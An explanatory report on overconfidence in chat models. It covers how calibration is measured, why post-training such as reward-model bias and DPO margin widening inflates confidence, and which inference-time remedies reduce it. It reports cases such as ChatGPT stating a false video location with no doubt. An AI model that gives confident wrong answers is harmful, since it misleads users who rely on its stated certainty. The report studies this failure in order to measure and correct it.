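# Reducing Overconfidence in Language Model Answers at Inference Time

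## What does it mean for a language model to be overconfident?

A large language model is a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Its answers can convey confidence through a percentage, a word like "probably", or a flat statement. The model is overconfident when the confidence it conveys is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Some remedies require further training, while others work at inference time, when people use the finished model and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) no longer change.

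In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several chatbots about claims circulating online. When asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT wrongly replied that the clip "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024" and showed a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. The reply expressed no doubt, and its detail made it look checked. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the consumer product and supplied links to social media posts instead of the video files. Those objections affect how often ordinary users would encounter such an error, but they don't excuse the answer, because a model that could not see the video had even more reason to say that it could not identify the location.

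For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but others presented outdated information as current or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

Cases like these show that chatbots state wrong answers confidently, but measuring overconfidence requires knowing how confident the model was in every answer, including the right ones.

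### Confidence, calibration and plain error

A language model's confidence in an answer is its stated chance of being right. If it gives answers at 90% confidence, about nine in ten of them should be correct, so a single wrong answer doesn't show that the model is overconfident unless its stated confidence was 100%. Forty wrong answers in a hundred at 90% confidence are strong evidence of overconfidence. If the 90% were accurate and the errors independent, about ten answers would be wrong, with a standard deviation of three, and chance would practically never produce forty.

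A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which answers will be wrong. They also checked the public documentation of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

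The simplest measure of overconfidence, the overconfidence gap, comes from psychology and is mean confidence minus accuracy. In the example above, it is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) computed the gap for eleven models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a gap of nine points.

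The gaps behind that average vary considerably, depending on the questions as well as the model. In one of the six sets, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The true probability came from official life tables. For the narrowest margin, one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. On easy tests, such as school-level reading questions, nearly all the models were underconfident.

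A model can have no gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy and still be overconfident in some of its answers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, points out that a model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Suppose a model gives fifty answers at 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and fifty at 55%, of which 70% are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, but the 95% answers are wrong 20% of the time, four times as often as their stated confidence implies. Overconfidence often occurs at high confidence levels. On the culturally specific factual questions of *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most models were right only 20–50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence.

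Researchers use "overconfident" in different ways. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of clinical questions, treats overconfidence as a systematic tendency, as this report does. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) defines an "overconfident error" as any single wrong answer whose confidence passes a threshold. By that definition, a perfectly calibrated model still makes ten overconfident errors in every hundred answers it gives with 90% confidence.

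### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

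p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A base model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, and it continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on example responses and with reinforcement learning, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. This post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which responds to requests.

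A chat model still continues a single stream of text. The chat template is a fixed format that uses special markers to show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin, and the model continues from the last marker. The same answer can therefore be placed in either turn. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign more confidence to an answer in their own turn than to the same answer in the user's.

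### Six signals of confidence

Suppose a user asks a chat model, "In what year did Glasgow Central Station open?" The right answer is 1879, but the model answers 1876, the year another Glasgow terminus opened. The figures below are invented, but a researcher could obtain each from a real model.

The most direct method is to ask the model for a number along with its answer, such as "1876, 90% confident". The model may also hedge unprompted, as in "It probably opened in 1876." Both count as verbalized confidence, but with a hedge the reader has to judge how much confidence "probably" conveys. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had native speakers of seven languages mark the lowest and highest confidence that hedged answers conveyed. For English, the two marks were 23 points apart on average, so a hedge corresponds more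 to a range than to a single value.

Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. If the model gave the token "18" a probability of 0.95 and then "76" a probability of 0.60, the answer "1876" has a probability of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Longer answers have lower products simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often correct for length. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "1876" and "It opened in 1876", also divide the probability between them. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D directly.

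P(True) requires a second step, in which the researcher shows the model the question with the proposed answer, 1876, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of "true", here perhaps 0.70. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, which rules this version out. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes asking the true-or-false question several times and using the share of "true" replies instead.

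Agreement among repeated answers is another measure of confidence that needs only the model's text. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives 1876 six times, 1879 three times and 1880 once, its confidence in 1876 is 60%. This requires generating ten answers instead of one.

Last, the model may abstain and reply "I don't know". An abstention doesn't include a numerical confidence, but if a system abstains only when its confidence is low, the user can infer that it tends to be more confident in the answers it does give.

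| Signal | In the example | Does a user see it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 90% | Yes, on request | Text output, one answer |
| Hedging words | "probably" | Yes | Text output, one answer |
| Token confidence | 57% | No | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | 70% | No | Token probabilities, or repeated true-or-false questions |
| Agreement | 60% | Only by asking again | Text output, several answers |
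| Abstention | "I don't know" in place of 1876 | Yes | Text output, one answer |

One wrong answer can thus have four different confidence levels, one for each signal. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedging words and stated numbers, in that order. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work in which the stated numbers of chat models were sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. A claim to have reduced overconfidence therefore means little unless it names the signal. Users see only text, so correcting token confidence helps them only if a further step turns the corrected confidence into a number, a hedge or an abstention.

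### What "without retraining" allows

A method is inference-time if it leaves the answering model's weights unchanged. Examples include rewording the prompt, collecting several answers, and steering, which changes the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes) while it runs. Training a model on examples so that it appends accurate probabilities to its answers does not qualify, even though the result may look the same to a user.

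The boundary allows small components to be added beside the model. One is a correction, fitted to graded answers, that replaces the model's stated 90% with 60% if answers given at 90% are usually right about 60% of the time. Another is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the answer is right. Terranova and colleagues built a component that converts hedges into numbers, and their comparison suggests that such additions can be very simple. A lookup of the most similar expressions in their annotated collection differed from the human ratings by 7.5 points on average, while an eight-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned for the same job differed by 18.3. Even that fine-tuned converter would fall inside the boundary, because the model that answers the questions is unchanged.

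Anything fitted in this way needs graded examples, and it may fail on questions unlike them. Customers of closed commercial models also have far fewer methods to choose from. Of the 27 confidence methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, 11 need only the model's text output, while the other 16 need token probabilities or other internal values and so suit mainly open models, whose weights anyone can download.

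### Lower confidence, better-placed doubt, fewer errors

A smaller overconfidence gap can come about in quite different ways. Consider again the hundred answers at 90%, of which sixty are right.

The easiest way to close the gap between confidence and accuracy is to lower confidence on every answer. If the model gives 60% confidence to all hundred answers and sixty are right, it is calibrated on these questions. That gives an accurate figure to someone deciding whether to use the model at all, but it doesn't help anyone judge a single answer, because the forty wrong answers have the same confidence as the sixty right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly argue that a model that verbally hedges on every response gives no useful signal.

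Lowering confidence only on the wrong answers is far more useful. If confidence in those forty falls to 20% and the other sixty stay at 90%, mean confidence is 62%, the gap is two points, and a user knows which answers to check. This requires discrimination, a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. The evidence on whether models provide one is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found no clear difference between models' confidence in correct and incorrect answers. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relation between confidence and accuracy, and on most of their tests they had models reason step by step before stating probabilities.

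Making fewer errors also closes the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a search tool raises the number of right answers from 60 to 90 of 100, a confidence of 90% becomes accurate even though the model expresses it the same way. The user benefits, but the ten remaining errors are as hard to spot as before, and the gap is likely to return on harder questions. Michael and colleagues favor a similar explanation for the pattern in their own results, which is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence.

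Some methods pursue more than one of these aims at once. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* suppresses selected attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, to reduce confident errors while preserving accuracy. It treats the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and that probability as the model's confidence, so lowering the confidence far enough changes the answer. If option A falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and option B rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the model now answers B, which corrects an error if B is right and creates one if A is right. A change in confidence is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy before and after the intervention.

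## Why are chat models overconfident?

Chat models are generally worse calibrated than the base models they come from, which suggests that post-training is a cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six open base models with their chat versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. With the same plain prompt, the chat versions were 3.7 points more accurate on average, but the ECE of their token confidence was 13.1 points higher. Adding the chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

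Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even before post-training. When asked for a percentage, the base models had an ECE of 17 to 52 points, and the chat versions had an ECE of 41 to 71. Post-training therefore explains only part of the miscalibration in stated percentages.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Preference training follows, using pairs of responses to the same request and a rater's choice between them. Neither step normally requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy. In a 2025 paper cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

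### Reward models that favor confident replies

One form of preference training uses a reward model, a separate model trained to score the preferred response in each pair higher than the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to produce higher-scoring responses. If confident wording raises the score, the chat model can score higher without getting more answers right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor confidence by attaching different confidence scores to identical responses. One copy carried a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, even when raters had rejected the response.

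They also showed that the bias passes into the chat model. They corrected a reward model using examples in which high confidence raised the score of preferred responses and lowered the score of rejected ones. They then trained Llama3-8B once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one, using the same prompts. When answering without reasoning first, the chat model trained with the corrected reward model had a lower ECE for stated confidence on all six test sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, its ECE was 12 points instead of 22.

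Ordinary reinforcement learning less clearly makes calibration worse overall. It lowered ECE in nine of Leng and colleagues' twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B, although they describe it as harmful. On school-level math problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while ECE fell from 44 to 26 points. Both ECE figures are close to the share of wrong answers, as one would expect from a model that states nearly full confidence every time, so calibration improved because the model made fewer errors.

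Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared how five reward models scored answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five favored unhedged wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers didn't train chat models with these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias chat models would learn.

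### How preference training widens margins

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. For each pair it minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β × Δ)

Δ = ln [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − ln [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −β × σ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ. Increasing Δ, the gap between the two responses, therefore always lowers the loss, however far ahead the preferred response already is. The formula doesn't depend on whether the model has learned the facts involved.

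A model's confidence in a token depends on a similar gap between the scores of individual tokens. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With two candidates, a margin of m between their scores gives the leader a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 62% for a margin of 0.5 and 98% for a margin of 4. If the margin grows, a model that was unsure whether Glasgow Central opened in 1876 or 1879 could become almost certain of 1876 without learning anything about the station. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern on multiple-choice questions as "preference collapse", in which models concentrate on one option whether or not it is right.

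The formula applies to the training pairs, so it doesn't prove that this happens on factual questions. The pressure also weakens quickly, and when βΔ reaches 4, it is less than 4% of what it was at zero. Experiments have to measure whether the widening carries over to other questions.

### Confident errors before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions from the public datasets PopQA and TriviaQA. It measured token confidence, using the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities to correct for length, but did not measure stated confidence. It counted wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more as confident errors. Two annotators checked a sample of 500 and confirmed that 493 were factual errors.

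The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the chat models made 10 to 35 times as many. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of answers at 0.95 or above that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Increase | Confident answers that were wrong, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% → 24.8% |
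| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% → 23.5% |

The increase is partly due to chat models giving far more answers at this level of confidence, including right ones. But a calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. The base models stayed within that limit, while the chat models' error rates were well above 5%.

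Huang and colleagues also gave three chat models questions without the chat template, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the template. Qwen3-8B still made 4.1 times as many confident errors as its base version, LLaMA-3-8B made 6.0 times as many, and Mistral-7B made 13.7 times as many. The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.

The counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 as a chat model with the template and 108 without it, so removing the template eliminated 529 of the 619 additional errors. It eliminated about half of the additional errors for one of the other two models and about two thirds for the other. The prompts also differed, since the base models received two worked examples and the chat models without a template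 received none. The MMLU comparison, which used the same prompt for both versions, is better evidence that the training itself harms calibration.

Other figures in the paper also conflict. With the template, Qwen3-8B makes 35.4 times as many confident errors as its base model in the main results, but 10.0 times as many in the template test. The chat models are 8 to 11 points less accurate than the base models in the main results, but more accurate in an appendix. The direction of the effect on confident errors is the same throughout, but the exact multiples are unreliable.

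### Which part of post-training is responsible?

Tülu 3, a chat model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, has publicly available versions from each stage of its training. On the same questions, Huang and colleagues counted 63 confident errors for the base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The average margin at the first answer token grew from 1.26 to 2.02. The last stage rewards correct answers and doesn't use human preferences, so raters' preference for confident replies can't fully explain the overconfidence.

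In a second experiment, the researchers tested the margin's effect directly by training the Mistral-7B chat model with DPO for ten passes through the data, with and without a cap on how far Δ could reduce the loss. Without the cap, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, compared with 1,559 after eight passes with the cap. This is good evidence that widening margins cause confident errors, at least in prolonged training, though the cap prevented only 39 after a single pass.

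But post-training doesn't always make a model's confidence less reliable. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration to a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The training data covered the same tasks as the test and included examples of self-evaluation. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), Li, Du and colleagues gave one seven-billion-parameter model three kinds of further training and tested it on math problems. After reinforcement learning, the model's token confidence before it began reasoning was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve. But its confidence over the completed reasoning was useful. Voting only among the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy after supervised fine-tuning.

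### Confidence that appears in the last layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would favor if it stopped there. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the margin between the top two tokens stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26, then passed 4.0 in the last few layers.

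Correct answers followed the same pattern, as did the base model's few confident errors. The researchers selected only answers that finished at 0.95 or above, which guaranteed a large final margin in every group. The layer results show where confidence appears, but the evidence for a link to post-training comes from comparing training stages.

When the Mistral-7B chat model was confidently wrong, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 42 among the model's predictions on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, and 6 on TriviaQA. For obscure facts, a remedy can therefore rarely succeed by promoting the model's second choice, and it is usually better for the model to express doubt.

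Confident errors were also stable. When the researchers drew ten new answers to each question, 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged. This undermines semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread across groups as a sign of error. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random right answer as more certain than a random wrong one, was 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for chat models, about the same as guessing (0.5). The paper reports these figures in its analysis of confident errors but doesn't specify which answers they cover. If they cover only answers with confidence of 0.95 or above, they are weak evidence of how well sampling works on a normal mix of answers.

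### Five remedies at inference time

Huang and colleagues then tried five remedies on 4,422 questions, half of which the models had answered confidently and wrongly and half confidently and correctly. An error counted as removed if the model abstained, hedged or gave the right answer. The researchers required each remedy to keep at least 97% of the right answers. These are the main results, for LLaMA-3-8B:

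| Remedy | What it does | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary prompting | Tells the model to admit when it is unsure | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Self-correction | Shows the model its answer and asks it to check | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Voting | Takes the most common of ten sampled answers | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Layer-contrastive decoding | Subtracts an earlier layer's token scores from the last layer's | 8.3% | 97.1% |
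| Entropy thresholds | Abstains when probability is spread too widely over tokens | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The paper summarizes this as a reduction of at most 4.8% to 8.3% with 97% of right answers kept, but only the last three remedies in the table kept that many.

The figures for cautionary prompting also appear to mix two models. In the appendix, Qwen3-8B kept 65.2% of its right answers under the prompt, which removed 74.8% of its confident errors, not 5.6%. The prompt had almost no effect on LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing 5.0% of confident errors and keeping 98.7% of right answers. For Qwen3-8B, it removed 240 more errors than right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a confident error is than an unnecessary "I don't know", and applying the 97% rule means deciding that in advance.

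### Can the effect be undone without retraining?

Huang and colleagues found that five inference-time methods removed few confident errors from models of this size when the methods were allowed to lose almost no right answers. They conclude that inference-time methods cannot undo the widening of margins and that developers must change the training, but their test is too narrow to support that.

Some of their own results suggest the opposite. Dropping the chat template, which anyone running an open model can do, cut confident errors by 47% to 83%, although the paper doesn't report how many confident right answers were also lost. Giving Mistral-7B a passage or database entry with the correct facts fixed 57% of its confident errors, after allowing for the effect of the new prompt format. This is a best case, since a real search may not find the right passage. Probes trained on the model's activations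 separated confident right answers from confident errors with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the later layers, even after ten passes of DPO. The activations therefore still contain information about correctness, but the researchers didn't use these probes when they tested remedies.

The test also left out recalibration, which changes the confidence attached to an answer without changing the answer. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the token scores by one number before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by 4 reduces a margin of 4 to 1 and lowers the top token's probability from 98% to 73%. This directly reverses the widening, but it would not count under the study's rules because the model still gives the same answer without a hedge.

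*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses the temperature without graded answers, by bringing the chat model's probabilities as close as possible to its base model's and giving less weight to questions on which the two disagree. On multiple-choice medical questions, this cut Llama-3-8B's ECE from 23.1 to 2.8 points, and the average across twelve chat models was 5.1. The method requires access to the base model and doesn't correct wrong answers.

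*BaseCal* (2026) uses base models to correct chat models' confidence, but base models are not always a good reference. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that confidence taken from base models did worse than agreement among repeated answers for all five Qwen3 models it tested.

*The Alignment Paradox* measured only token confidence, so it provides no evidence on whether prompts, recalibration or steering can improve the percentages that models state. Steering could act on the internal components that inflate stated confidence, which none of the five remedies did.

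## How is a reduction in overconfidence measured?

Whether a prompt, a recalibration or a steering method counts as a success depends on the score used to judge it, and some scores improve even when users learn nothing about which answers to doubt. Take again the model that answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 60 right. Two methods change its confidence without changing its answers:

- Correction A states 60% on every answer.
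- Correction B states 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% on the other 40, of which 6 are right.

Both corrections remove the overconfidence, but only Correction B helps a user see which answers to doubt, because 34 of the 40 errors are among the 40 answers to which it assigns 15% confidence.

The measures below use only each answer's confidence, from 0 to 1, and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

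### The overconfidence gap and ECE

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is 0.30 for the original model, and both corrections reduce it to zero. For Correction B, mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, which equals the accuracy.

The gap can be zero even when the model is overconfident on some answers, because underconfidence on others can cancel it out. With a hypothetical Correction C, the model states 90% confidence on 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 25 are right. Mean confidence is again 60%, which matches accuracy, but the model is 20 points overconfident on the first 50 answers and 20 points underconfident on the rest.

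*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a real case of this cancellation in Laya, a small open model that outputs decisions with probabilities instead of text. Its overall gap was +0.027, which looks negligible, but single groups of questions contributed as much as +0.057, and underconfidence elsewhere canceled part of that. In one group of 270 questions, the 240 answers with confidence above 0.8 were overconfident by 0.23 on average. Because of this cancellation, the mix of questions also affects the average gap. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on easy questions, so adding more easy questions would shrink the average gap without any change in the models.

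ECE prevents groups with different confidence from canceling out. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

ECE is 0.30 for the original model, 0.20 for Correction C, and zero for Corrections A and B. Because ECE uses absolute values, an ECE of 0.20 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or both, so a study of overconfidence should also report the signed gap. Errors can still cancel within a bin, for example if history answers given with 90% confidence are right less than 90% of the time and geography answers given with the same confidence are right more than 90% of the time. ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins, and it is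 biased in small samples.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The original model has a single point, at confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60. Correction A moves that point onto the diagonal, and Correction B replaces it with two widely separated points on the diagonal.

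Reliability diagrams are most useful for showing at which confidence levels a model is miscalibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) plotted the stated confidence of an eight-billion-parameter model that predicts news events. The model was nearly calibrated below 50%, but its forecasts at 75% came true only 44% of the time, and those at 93% only 70% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a standard diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few answers. Sarfati and colleagues therefore drew larger markers for bins with more forecasts.

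### How to reach zero ECE without any information

Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can reach zero ECE by reporting that accuracy as the confidence for every answer, as Correction A does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this as a weakness of ECE, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that a constant confidence gives a model no basis for choosing which questions to decline.

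In practice, a method can reduce expected calibration error (ECE) by lowering confidence on all questions alike. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, which is high enough to have this effect. ECE fell because average confidence moved closer to average accuracy.

High accuracy can also make ECE look good. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 99% has an ECE of only 0.04, although it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about this case. A low ECE from a strong model on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones.

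### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = mean of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. In the original example, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones add up to 33, and dividing by 100 answers gives a score of 0.33. Correction A scores 0.24 and Correction B scores 0.105.

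A little algebra explains the difference. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through it in full. Take a group of answers that all have confidence p, of which a share q are right. Their mean squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, because (p − q)² is zero only when its stated confidence p equals that chance, q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is near zero when the answers in the group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

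Now average over all groups, where w is each group's share of the answers and a is the overall accuracy. The average of q(1 − q) equals a(1 − a) minus the spread of the groups' accuracies around a, so

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

The sum Σ w(p − q)² is the calibration error, which measures the same gaps between confidence and accuracy as ECE but squares them. The sum Σ w(q − a)² is the resolution, which is large when the model's confidence sorts its answers into groups with very different accuracy. The last term, a(1 − a), is the outcome uncertainty, which depends only on the share of answers that are right. Allan Murphy introduced this decomposition in a 1973 paper on weather forecasting.

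| | Gap | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Correction A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Correction B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| Correction C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Correction A improves the Brier score by removing the calibration error, and Correction B improves it further by adding resolution. Correction C contains some information about which answers are right, but it scores worse than the constant 60% because its calibration error outweighs its resolution. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the total alone, so a study that reports a lower Brier score should also report its calibration error and resolution.

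Comparing Brier scores between models is harder because their accuracy differs. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model it tested, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. The benchmark therefore calls Opus the best calibrated, but this doesn't follow, because resolution also lowers the Brier score. Resolution must have contributed to Opus's score. Without it, even a perfectly calibrated model can score no lower than its outcome uncertainty, which is 0.143 at 82.7% accuracy and must have been higher for the less accurate Opus.

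The split of the Brier score is exact only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied it to two families of reasoning models, and the combined parts differed from the true Brier score of stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.006. That difference is too small to affect the paper's main result, that stated confidence had high calibration error and low resolution, while a probe on the models' activations had almost no calibration error and higher resolution.

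### AUROC measures order, not level

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies.

Pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. For the original model and Correction A, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Under Correction B, the right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 pairs. Another 528 pairs are ties, because both answers are at 90% or both at 15%. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875.

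AUROC depends only on the order of the answers when ranked by confidence. If Correction B's confidence values were 99% instead of 90%, and 80% instead of 15%, its AUROC would still be 0.875, but its overconfidence gap would be 0.31, slightly worse than the original model's. A higher AUROC is therefore not evidence of less overconfidence. A correction that changes the confidence values but keeps their order cannot raise AUROC.

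Published results show that ECE and AUROC can vary independently. Sarfati and colleagues compared their forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe's. AUROC was nearly the same for both (0.758 for stated confidence and 0.756 for the probe), but ECE was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model to state its confidence more accurately. On general questions unlike its mathematical training data, ECE fell from 46.9 to 25.5 points, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. Judged by ECE alone, this was a clear success, but the model had become worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The method retrains the model, but an inference-time method could have the same effect.

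### Risk and coverage

In many systems, the software acts on an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise withholds it or passes it to a person. Coverage is the share of questions on which the system acts. Risk, also called selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = answers at or above the threshold / all answers

risk = wrong answers at or above the threshold / all answers at or above it

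The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold moves. For the original model and Correction A, any threshold accepts either all the answers or none. Accepting a random subset lowers coverage but leaves the expected risk at 40%. With Correction B, a threshold between 15% and 90% gives 60% coverage at 10% risk. To reach 80% coverage, the system would have to accept a random half of the answers with 15% confidence, which would raise the expected risk to 29%.

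Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show how little a low ECE can be worth here. They had a two-billion-parameter model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension, and 81% of the answers were right. They then compared several confidence scores by the coverage each allowed if the accepted answers had to be at least 95% accurate:

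| Confidence score | ECE | Resolution | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Number stated in a separate check by the same model | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Laya's probability | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Token confidence | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

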